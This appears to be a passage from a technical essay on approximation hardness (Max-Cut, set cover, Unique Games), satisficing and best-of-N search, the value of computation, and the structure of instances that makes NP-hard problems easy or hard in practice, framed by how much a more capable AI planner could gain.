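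Four clauses can replace each equation. Four of the eight settings of x, y and z make the sum even, and each clause excludes one of them. All four clauses are therefore true when the equation holds, and exactly three are true when it fails. If nearly all the equations can hold at once, nearly all the clauses can be true, but if only about half can hold, the share of true clauses is at most about 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. Håstad needed a further argument to show that the 7/8 limit also applies to formulas whose clauses can all be true at once.

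*Set cover* has the same pattern with a worse ratio. Suppose a health service must choose sites for ambulance stations so that each of n towns is within reach of a station. The greedy method repeatedly picks the site that reaches the most uncovered towns. Let k be the smallest number of stations that can cover every town. At every stage, those k stations would cover all the remaining towns, so at least one of them would cover 1/k or more of those towns, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After t choices, at most n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ towns are left, which is less than n × e^(−t/k). When t reaches k ln n, this is less than 1, so no towns are left. With 1,000 towns and a best plan of 10 stations, the greedy method never needs more than 70.

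Uriel Feige proved the matching lower bound in 1996. He gave each rule of a hard labelling problem its own block of m towns and divided each block into k equal districts in many different random ways. Choosing a label means choosing a site, which covers one district in each block it belongs to. If the labels obey the rules, the k districts chosen in a block come from the same division and cover it completely. If the labels conflict, the districts come from unrelated divisions and each covers only about 1/k of the towns still uncovered, so about k ln m sites are necessary. The blocks can be so large that ln m is almost ln n. Feige needed an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but Dinur and David Steurer removed it in 2014, so no fast method can guarantee a ratio better than (1 − ε) ln n unless P = NP.

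The largest group of mutual friends is far harder to approximate. Suppose someone makes a new network out of ordered pairs of people, and links two pairs if their first members are friends or the same person, and likewise their second members. The size of the largest group in the new network is the square of the size of the largest in the old. A method that always found a group at least half the largest size could therefore be run on the new network to find a group about 71 per cent as large as the best in the old one, and repeating the step would bring the figure as close to 100 per cent as desired. The PCP theorem shows that some percentage below 100 can't be guaranteed, so no fixed percentage can be, however small.

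David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks of n people that contain a group of n^(1−ε) mutual friends from those whose largest such group has at most n^ε. With a million people and ε = 0.1, those group sizes are about 250,000 and 4, although the theorem is about how the difficulty grows with n, not about networks of any single size.

### The Unique Games theorem

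For Max-Cut and many similar problems, the PCP theorem left a gap between the best algorithm and the best hardness proof. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture to close it. A *unique game* is a label-cover problem in which the label at one end of a link leaves exactly one allowed label at the other, as in "this clock is three hours ahead of that one". If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one label, following the links, and trying another guess if a contradiction appears. Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture* was that the problem becomes hard when even a few rules must fail. Specifically, for every ε > 0, with enough labels, it would be NP-hard to tell games in which a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold at once from games in which at most a fraction ε can.

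In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell proved that, if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best ratio that any fast method can guarantee for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to every *constraint satisfaction problem*, in which the goal is to assign labels from a fixed list to variables so that as many rules as possible hold, and each rule involves a fixed number of variables. If the conjecture is true, one standard semidefinite program gives the best ratio that any fast method can guarantee for each of these problems.

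OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, as part of a collection of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the certificate runs to 475 files and also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on equations from scratch.

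According to Xie, the main novelty is a new way of encoding labels. The test makes random changes that almost never affect the answer read from a valid encoding. Any table that often passes this test must have a simple structure, which the proof can use to recover a label. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the encoding "alien craziness", according to her husband (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

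The release also contains hardness proofs that bypass the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of its results in computer science and related fields, lists three that matter here:

- Guaranteeing more than the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Before the release, the best proof excluded only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.
- Guaranteeing a ratio below 2 is NP-hard for *vertex cover*, which asks for the fewest junctions where cameras could watch every street. The previous limit was √2. A ratio of 2 is easy to reach by repeatedly picking an unwatched street and putting a camera at both ends, since any solution needs at least one of the two.
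- No fixed ratio is possible for removing the fewest items from a network of one-way links so that no loops remain, unless P = NP. A planner faces this problem when tasks depend on each other in circles and some have to go.

Moshkovitz noted that a direct proof also covers constraint satisfaction problems in general. Raghavendra's result therefore no longer depends on the conjecture, only on P ≠ NP. This is also true of other work that starts from unique games, such as the hardness part of *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026).

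Fei and colleagues proved a relative of the conjecture in which the gap starts from perfect solutions. They rushed to publish as rumours of OpenAI's proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). They showed that if exams with a student in common need different time slots, finding a valid timetable with any fixed number of slots, even a thousand, is NP-hard even when three would be enough. Earlier work had shown this only for up to five slots. The number of slots that the best fast method needs grows slightly more slowly than the fifth root of the number of exams.

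The index lists no new results on knapsack, delivery tours, set cover or the largest group of friends, so the older ratios for those problems still apply.

| Problem | Best guarantee of a fast method | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any chosen accuracy | The exact optimum |
| Tours on a flat map | Any chosen accuracy | The exact optimum |
| Metric tours | Just under 3/2 | Within about 1% of the optimum |
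| Three-literal clauses | 7/8 | More than 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | More than 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Less than 2 |
| Set cover | About ln n | Less than (1 − ε) ln n |
| Largest group of friends | Almost nothing | A ratio of n^(1−ε) |

Here too, an NP-hard problem may take less than exponential time. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer found a method for unique games that takes about 2 to the power of n^δ steps, where δ shrinks as the fraction of bad rules shrinks. This is consistent with OpenAI's theorem because the translation from formulas to games is enormous. Xie describes its exponent as "tower-like", a stack of powers of powers.

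### Approximate strategies and hidden information

For games of strategy, the natural approximation is an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, two players can reach an ε of 1/2 in three choices. Anne picks any move, Bob picks his best reply to it, and Anne picks her best reply to that. Anne then plays her two moves with equal probability, and Bob sticks to his reply. Each of them is playing a best reply half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. The best fast methods have reduced ε to about 1/3.

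Solutions with smaller errors take more computation to find. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that an ε-equilibrium always exists in which each player chooses uniformly at random from a short list of moves, which may include repeats. They showed this by sampling moves at random from a true equilibrium, where about 12 ln n/ε² draws are enough to estimate the payoffs of all n moves at once to within a small error. A computer can therefore find an ε-equilibrium by searching every list of that length.

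For a fixed ε, the search takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. This *quasi-polynomial* time grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The search is still impractical, because 1,000 moves and an error of 0.1 require lists about 8,300 moves long.

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that if the path-following problem that defines PPAD takes nearly exponential time, then for some small fixed error no method can be much faster. That assumption resembles the Exponential Time Hypothesis but concerns a different problem, and the refutation does not settle it. A planner who can't predict its rivals can therefore find moderately good strategies with little computation, but very good ones probably take too long to find in large games without special structure.

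Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved in 2001 that planning with hidden information can be hard even when a near-optimal solution would be enough. For several kinds of partially observed decision process, no fast method can get within a constant factor of the best policy unless complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be equal.

A simplified version of the formula game from the previous section shows why. In each of 10m rounds, the game secretly picks one of a formula's m clauses at random, and the agent sets all the variables without knowing which. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if its settings make the secret clause true in every round. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can always win. If not, it fails each round with probability at least 1/m, so its chance of winning is at most (1 − 1/m)^(10m), which is less than 1 in 22,000.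 A method that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best expected reward would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

### What the ratios mean for a stronger planner

For three-literal clauses, vertex cover and set cover, a method that fits in a few lines already has essentially the best guarantee any fast method can have, if P ≠ NP. A more intelligent AI could not beat that guarantee. On the hardest instances of these problems, extra thinking helps little until the amount of computation becomes astronomical. This is good support for the premise that the best agent is only slightly ahead, but only for tasks that resemble those instances.

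A guarantee limits how badly a method can do, but doesn't predict how it will do on a particular instance. The greedy method may need 70 stations on the worst possible map but only 11 on a real one, where a better planner could save at most one station. Only measurements on real instances can show how much room for improvement is left, as solver records do for tours.

The same theorems suggest that an agent can gain far more by recognizing a pattern where the guaranteed ratio is very poor than it can on three-literal clauses, where at most an eighth of the score is left to win. A timetable might need three slots or hundreds, and the largest group of friends that a planner finds might be thousands of times smaller than the largest that exists. The theorems don't show how often real instances have such patterns, or whether an AI would see patterns that people miss. Fortnow is optimistic about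 how often they do. He recalls in Computational Complexity arguing in 2022 that people were heading for "Optiland", where they would enjoy the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography.

The value of a better solution also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the best division into shifts separates 990 of 1,000 quarrelling pairs. In a case this favourable, Goemans and Williamson's method guarantees about 936 on average, or 95 per cent of the best. But it may leave 64 pairs together, while the best division leaves 10. OpenAI also proved that no fast method can keep the number of pairs left together within any fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. If each remaining quarrel does real harm, the best division is more than six times as good. A manager who is *satisficing*, or stopping at the first option that is good enough, may not care about the difference.

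## Mathematical models of when further search pays

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the case for satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), before anyone had defined NP-hardness. He proposed that people set an *aspiration level*, a standard that an option has to meet, and take the first option they find that meets it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon offered this as an alternative to the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows every option, calculates where each one leads and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people do this in any complex choice.

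One of his examples is a house seller who has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Suppose one offer comes each day, it is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the house must sell within three days. The seller should accept an offer if it is higher than what they can expect from waiting. On the last day they have to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day they should accept anything above $15,000. Following that rule from the second day brings in $16,250 on average, so on the first day they should accept anything above $16,250.

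But few sellers know the odds of future offers. In George Stigler's 1961 theory, a used-car buyer should keep looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected benefit. Simon (1978) objected in his Nobel lecture that this rule gives the buyer even more to calculate in a situation that was already too complicated. A limited agent who insists on the optimum also has to find the optimal way to search for it. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts.

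### The best of N tries

Returns to search can diminish even when the problem isn't computationally hard. Suppose a planner draws up N plans independently, scores each one and keeps the best. The last plan is as likely as any other to be the best, so it beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/N. The economist Charles Jones explains in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that this is true for any distribution of quality, as long as ties don't occur. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives an average of only about 14 new bests in a million tries, with about half of them in the first thousand.

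The size of each improvement depends on the distribution of plan quality. If it is normal, the chance that a plan is more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N plans should be near the level that one plan in N exceeds, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N).

苏剑林's *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* (2025) gives a short proof that the average quality of the best of N plans is at most √(2 ln N). Let M be the quality of the best plan, and E[M] its average. For any positive t, e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM), because the exponential curve bends upwards. That average is at most the sum of the averages of e^(tX) over all N plans, where X is a plan's quality. This sum is N × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t =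 √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

The formula gives the right growth rate but overstates the expected best draw at practical sample sizes. For a million draws it gives 5.26 standard deviations, while *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) computed 4.86. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact figures of 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, a better approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24.

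A planner who goes from a thousand tries to a million therefore gains 1.6 standard deviations, and going to a billion adds only 1.2 more. These returns are slightly worse than logarithmic. The same arithmetic applies when a language model writes many answers and a checker keeps the best.

### Thin and heavy tails

Other distributions give very different returns. In a *Pareto* distribution, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β), so the best of N grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, quadrupling the number of tries doubles the quality of the best plan. The table gives the average best of N for four distributions. Each row has its own unit, so only the growth along a row is meaningful.

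| Distribution of quality | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Levels off at 1 |
| Normal (in standard deviations above average) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | About √(2 ln N) |
| Exponential (average 1) | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | About ln N |
| Pareto (β = 2, minimum 1) | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 | About √N |

The scale used to measure quality also matters. Suppose scores are normally distributed and each extra standard deviation doubles a plan's monetary value. The best of a thousand plans is then worth about 9 times as much as a typical plan, and the best of a million about 29 times as much.

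Jones uses these growth rates to ask how an economy can keep growing if each new idea is a draw from a fixed distribution. Exponential growth in the number of draws is enough if the distribution is Pareto, but it produces only linear growth if the distribution is exponential. If ideas are recipes, however, n ingredients can make 2ⁿ recipes. The best of 2ⁿ draws from an exponential distribution grows in proportion to n, so each new ingredient adds about the same amount to the best recipe.

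This turns the exponential growth in possibilities that makes planning hard into a source of better plans. But it works only if somebody can evaluate the recipes, and testing them one at a time takes 2ⁿ steps. Jones assumes that researchers learn the value of every recipe their ingredients can make. A planner would need a way to rule out most combinations without trying them.

### Blind and guided search

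Independent draws describe a blind searcher, who learns nothing useful from earlier tries. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices and scores a point for each right one. Random plans score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of a million scores about 74. A blind searcher would need about 10³⁰ tries to reach 100, while a planner who changes one choice at a time and keeps each change that raises the score gets there after scoring 101 plans.

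The guided planner succeeds because each choice contributes separately to the score. When choices interact, changing one at a time can lead to a plan that no single change improves, even though a much better plan exists. Many real problems probably lie between these cases.

Simon estimated how much guidance helps in chess by working through two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He looked for moves that might lead to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, which left fewer than 100 lines to examine in each position. This was a rough test by one person and didn't show that he had found the best moves.

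### The value of another minute of thought

In the 1960s Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate the value of a piece of information. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea in 1991 to information an agent gets by thinking. In the notation of *Learning to select computations* (2017), the *value of computation* VOC(c, b) is the expected improvement in the decision if an agent with beliefs b performs computation c and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing. The agent should act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

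Suppose an agent must choose between two delivery plans. Plan A earns $100. Plan B earns $120 if all the deliveries fit their time windows and $60 if they don't, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. B is worth $90 on average, so without further thought the agent would choose A. The agent already has all the data it needs to work out whether the deliveries fit, but the calculation would take one minute and the delay would cost $4.

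- Half the time the check shows that B works. The agent switches and gains $20.
- Half the time it shows that B fails. The agent stays with A and gains nothing.

The expected gain is $10, or $6 after the cost of the minute, so the agent should think. If a minute cost $12, the agent should act at once. If A earned $125, the check would be worthless, because neither result could change the decision.

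The words "continues in the best way" matter when a single step of thought is useless alone. Suppose B has to pass two independent tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of success and a minute to check, and earns $150 if it passes both and $40 otherwise. After passing one test, B is worth $95 on average, which is still less than A's $100, so an agent who looks only one minute ahead won't start checking. But an agent who is willing to check both tests has a one in four chance of gaining $50, which is worth $12.50 on average. It makes the second check only if B passes the first, so the expected cost is $6 and the net value of thinking is $6.50.

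The same reasoning gives the best aspiration level when the odds are known. Suppose the values of plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000, and each new plan costs $10 to produce. The agent should stop at the first plan that one more try would improve on by less than $10 on average. This level is $1,940 above the average plan, and reaching it takes 38 tries on average. If a try costs only $1, the level rises to $2,720 and takes about 300 tries. Cutting the cost of a try from $10 to $1 therefore makes the agent $780 better off on average, after paying for the tries.

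Finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that perfect reasoning about what to think about can be worse than none, since it may take more computation to reach the same decision. Cruder reasoning of this kind still helps in Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs often use to judge moves by sampling how play might continue. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), researchers significantly improved such searches by using the value of information to choose which first move to sample next.

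### The best program for a limited machine

Since deciding what to compute also takes computation, Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the optimization from the agent to its designer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Such an agent may use crude shortcuts. They contrast it with a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

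This definition helps separate two advantages an AI might have over people: a faster machine and a better program. The best-of-N figures describe how much a faster machine gains from blind search. They don't limit how much a better program could gain, because nobody knows how far human planning is from the best program a human brain could run.

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths use a similar idea to study people. In *resource-rational analysis*, a researcher specifies the task, the basic operations the mind can perform and the mental resources each one uses, then works out which strategy best balances results against resources used. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis.

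Under such an analysis, very brief thinking can look sensible. Suppose a person's knowledge makes one option 70 per cent likely to be the better one, but the person can use that knowledge only by imagining possible outcomes. Choosing on the basis of one imagined outcome is right 58 per cent of the time. Following the majority of three is right 61 per cent of the time, and imagining more outcomes never raises this above 70 per cent. Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that when each such sample takes time, deciding after one or a few is often best.

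A researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable penalties for computation, so these models are convincing only when independent evidence fixes those penalties. Even if human shortcuts are the best possible for human brains, a machine that can do more computation with the same resources should meet a higher standard.

### Rivals and fixed standards

One objection to satisficing is that rivals can change what counts as good enough. If two firms draw plans at random from the same distribution and the one with the best plan wins, a firm with N tries beats a firm with M tries with probability N/(N + M), since every plan is equally likely to be the best. A firm with 10,000 tries beats one with 1,000 about 91 per cent of the time, even though its best plan is on average only 0.6 standard deviations better if quality is normally distributed. Such a small edge can matter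 this much only if the better plan reliably wins, and real contests also involve luck and unequal resources.

Extra computing power doesn't always help both players in a game. Russell and Subramanian discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players know how many rounds they will play and can compute without limit, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

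Defenders of satisficing can reply that many tasks have absolute standards. Simon notes that a chess player who finds a forced mate doesn't look for a better one. Similarly, a mobilization plan is feasible if it needs no more workers and steel than the country has. He also argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. That example is weaker because a competitor's lower prices can turn a profit into a loss.

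Absolute standards don't always favour the weaker planner, either. Suppose a plan works only if it is 5 standard deviations above the weaker planner's average. That planner needs about 3.5 million tries on average to find one by blind search. A planner whose average plan is 2 standard deviations better, with the same spread, needs about 740. If the standard were at the weaker planner's average, that planner would need only two tries on average, and the stronger planner's advantage would hardly matter.

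### Which distribution real plans follow

None of these calculations can show how the quality of real plans is distributed. Jones says that real ideas may have a Pareto tail, and tests this indirectly. If they do, a constant flow of valuable new ideas can sustain steady growth because each success tends to be large, whereas with a thin tail successes are small and their number has to keep rising to sustain it. Patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which he takes as support for thin tails. But patent counts also depend on the law and on firms' incentives, and the behaviour of a whole economy is weak evidence about the plans open to one general or one delivery firm.

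Direct sampling has limits too. Sampling a hundred plans shows roughly how good the best of a hundred will be, but almost nothing about the best of a million, where the normal and Pareto curves differ most. Some tasks also have a best possible result, such as the shortest delivery tour, so the gains must eventually run out however quickly the first tries improve.

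## Theorems on typical and structured problems

Even an NP-hard problem may have very large families of easy instances, and a planner who knows an instance's structure may not have to search blindly. *Exploitable structure* is any regularity that lets a method avoid the worst case. Theorists have proved that fast methods exist for several kinds of structure.

### Narrow networks

Suppose a firm wants to open shops at the most profitable sites, but no two shops may be neighbours. On an arbitrary network of sites, this is at least as hard as finding the largest group of mutual friends, because swapping links and gaps turns a set of unlinked sites into a group of friends. But if the sites lie along a single road, a computer can solve the problem by moving along the road and storing two totals at each site:

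| Site | Profit | Best total with a shop here | Best total without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

Opening a shop at a site adds its profit to the previous "without" total, and leaving the site empty keeps the larger of the two previous totals. The best plan earns 12, from sites 2 and 4. A thousand sites need only 2,000 totals, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of sites. This technique is called *dynamic programming*, and Held and Karp's method for tours also uses it.

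On a grid of sites 10 wide and 1,000 long, the computer stores a total for each pattern of shops in the latest row. Each row has at most 1,024 patterns, so about a million totals are enough for the whole grid. On a grid 100 wide, a row could have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, which is too many for the method to be practical.

*Treewidth* extends this idea of width to any network. A tree decomposition covers the network with overlapping groups of items and arranges the groups in a tree. Every link must lie inside some group, and the groups that contain any one item must be connected in the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any decomposition. A road has treewidth 1, and a square grid w sites wide has treewidth w.

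Logical formulas also have a treewidth if we link variables that share a clause. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard theorem that, given a tree decomposition, a computer can decide whether a formula is satisfiable in time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the formula's length.

### A few decisive choices

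Satisfiability is easy when every clause has at most two literals, because making one literal false forces the other to be true, and a computer can follow the chain of forced values. Suppose instead that every clause has three literals, one of which is x or "not x". Setting x to either value makes some clauses true and shortens the rest to two literals. A computer can therefore solve the formula with two easy checks, one for each value of x, however many other variables it has.

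*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) defines a *backdoor* as a set of variables with at least one setting that leaves a formula a given fast method can solve. In a *strong* backdoor, every setting leaves such a formula. Anyone who knows a backdoor of b variables can solve the original formula with at most 2ᵇ runs of the fast method.

"Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity" measured backdoors with a modified solver that recorded the smallest number of variables it had to set before its simplification routine could solve the rest of the formula. A logistics planning formula with 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses had a backdoor of just 12 variables, which have 4,096 possible settings. In four other formulas, the backdoors contained between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent of the variables. These results can't show how common small backdoors are, because they cover only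 five formulas, all satisfiable.

A solver also has to find the backdoor. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, which is far too many to try. Williams and colleagues proved that a solver can finish in polynomial time if the backdoor has at most about log n variables and the solver has a good enough heuristic for guessing which variables belong to it. A more intelligent planner might therefore gain a lot by recognizing the dozen decisions that settle everything else. But *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows, under a weak assumption, that some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but hard to set correctly, so recognizing those decisions may not be enough.

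### Random noise

The *simplex method* is a popular way to solve linear programs. The inequalities in a linear program enclose a region with flat sides, and if a best solution exists, there is one at a corner. The method moves from corner to corner, never to a worse one. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty designed a slightly squashed cube in d dimensions on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ᵈ corners.

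In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2008), Spielman and Teng explained this contrast with an idea they had first presented in 2001. An opponent chooses an instance, and then every number in it receives a little random noise with standard deviation σ. The *smoothed* running time is the average over the noise, for the instance that makes this average largest. It equals the worst-case running time when there is no noise, and approaches the average over purely random instances as the noise becomes overwhelming. They proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the size of the linear program and 1/σ, so an instance that makes it slow must be finely tuned.

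For d variables, n inequalities and noise of size σ, the original bound was about n⁸⁶ × d⁵⁵ × σ⁻³⁰ steps, which is far too large to predict any real running time. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced it to about d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) × σ^(−1/2). They also showed that no version of the method can depend much less on the noise.

Linear programming is in P, but noise can also help with NP-hard problems such as knapsack. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, describes a method that adds items one at a time and discards every packing that is *dominated*, meaning that another packing is at least as light and at least as valuable, and strictly better in one respect. If three items weigh 1, 2 and 4 and their values equal their weights, all eight packings survive, because each heavier packing is worth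 more. With n items that double in this way, the method stores 2ⁿ packings. If the values are 3, 1 and 2 instead, only five packings survive.

René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved that such explosions are rare when the values are noisy, even if an opponent chooses the weights. According to *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010), the average running time is at most proportional to φn⁵, where φ is the highest probability density of any item's value and rises as the noise shrinks.

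*Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms* (Roughgarden, 2017) explains that noise makes a problem easy essentially when a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the numbers themselves, as opposed to the number of digits. Knapsack qualifies, since a table with an entry for each total value solves it. Noise therefore removes its hardness, which depends on exact digits. Finding the shortest delivery tour almost certainly stays hard under noise, because it is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2 kilometres, so its hardness comes from the pattern of connections.

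Even for the simplex method, smoothed analysis leaves gaps. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most real linear programs fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries are non-zero, while Spielman and Teng's noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, one version of the method still takes exponentially many steps on a Klee–Minty cube. Their own explanation relies partly on features of good solvers, which tolerate tiny violations of the inequalities and may slightly shift the limits at random. They proved that with such features the method takes polynomial time on average if the input is sensibly scaled.

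### Random instances and the satisfiability threshold

Average-case analysis draws the whole instance at random, with no opponent choosing any of it. In 1987 Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah gave a method for deciding whether a walker can visit every junction in a street network exactly once. If each pair of junctions has a street between them with some fixed probability, the method's average running time is proportional to the number of junctions. Such networks have many solutions. With 30 junctions and a probability of one half, an average of about 4 × 10²¹ round trips visit every junction once.

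Real street maps look nothing like the random inputs used in average-case results, which is the usual objection to such results. Spielman and Teng quote the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning that it is a mistake to think of a random matrix as a "typical" one.

Random instances can also be hard. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that for many types of problem the hard instances lie near a *phase transition*, where a small change in some quantity takes instances from nearly all solvable to nearly all unsolvable. Other researchers had found random satisfiability formulas surprisingly easy, but Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that this depended on how the formulas were generated.

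They built each clause from three different variables chosen at random and negated each one with probability one half. They varied the number of clauses per variable, using formulas with 20, 40 and 50 variables. Their solver used the Davis–Putnam procedure, which sets a variable, fills in every value that this forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. They measured effort by counting how often the procedure called itself, which doesn't depend on machine speed. The median effort was low for formulas with few clauses per variable, peaked at about 4.3, where roughly half the formulas were satisfiable, and then fell.

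Later calculations put the threshold at about 4.27 for large formulas. A simple estimate shows why a threshold must exist. Each clause is true for 7/8 of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and r clauses per variable has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn) satisfying assignments on average. This average shrinks towards zero as n grows if r is above 5.19. The actual threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average.

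Well below the threshold, solutions are so common that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, contradictions appear after a few choices. Near the threshold, as Gomes and Walsh explain, setting a variable leaves a smaller problem that tends to closely resemble the original, so the solver can't detect a wrong choice until it is deep in the search.

*On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* notes how quickly effort declines beyond the threshold in experiments, but this decline is among formulas of the same size. At any fixed ratio above the threshold, the effort Davis–Putnam solvers need still grows exponentially with formula size. This follows from a 1988 proof by Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi that nearly all formulas at such a ratio need exponentially long proofs of unsatisfiability in *resolution*, the proof system behind these solvers.

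In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced *survey propagation*, a method that borrows from the physics of disordered materials. It could solve formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, below the threshold, where earlier methods had struggled with far smaller formulas.

### Where known methods stall

No comparable improvement followed for finding the largest group of friends in a random network. Suppose each pair among a million people are friends with probability one half, and there are no special groups. The largest group of mutual friends almost certainly has about 33 members. A simple method keeps adding anyone who is friends with everyone chosen so far. Each addition halves the number of remaining candidates, so the method stops at about 20 members. In larger networks, the largest group is almost twice the size of the one this method finds.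 Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether a fast method could do better by any fixed percentage, and decades of attempts to find one failed.

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a partial explanation in 2014, now called the *overlap gap property*. In some random problems, any two near-optimal solutions have either a lot in common or very little, and no pair falls in between. This defeats every *stable* method, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the instance does:

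1. Take a random instance, record the method's answer, and replace the random entries one at a time until none of the original is left.
2. The last answer has little in common with the first, because the two instances are unrelated.
3. Each replacement changes the answer only slightly, so at some point the answer's overlap with the first one must lie inside the gap.
4. If the gap also applies to solutions of different instances along the way, the two answers can't both be near-optimal.

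Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág used a refined version of this argument for the shop problem on large random networks where each site has few links relative to the network's size. They proved that once the average site has many links, methods that decide each site by looking only at its surroundings get about half the largest possible number of shops.

The argument doesn't cover unstable methods, some of which succeed. For example, random systems of equations such as "x + y + z is odd" can have an overlap gap, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly when a solution exists. Proving that a problem in NP is hard on average for *every* fast method would also prove P ≠ NP, so existing results either restrict the methods or assume something unproved. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions when they choose problems to base codes on.

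### Predicting the speed of real solvers

Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and researchers have tried for decades to find out which structure makes this possible. Most of these solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused the contradiction and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

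*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) compared solving times with treewidth, backdoors and other measures on nearly 7,000 industrial and specially constructed formulas. Each measure correlated only weakly with solving time, although some combinations predicted it much better. Many industrial formulas have large treewidth but are still easy to solve, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021).

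Another candidate explanation was *community structure*, in which variables form clusters with few links between them. Industrial formulas have much more of it than random ones, and it correlates with solver speed. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) analysed random formulas with such clusters and concluded that community structure alone may not explain why solvers do so well.

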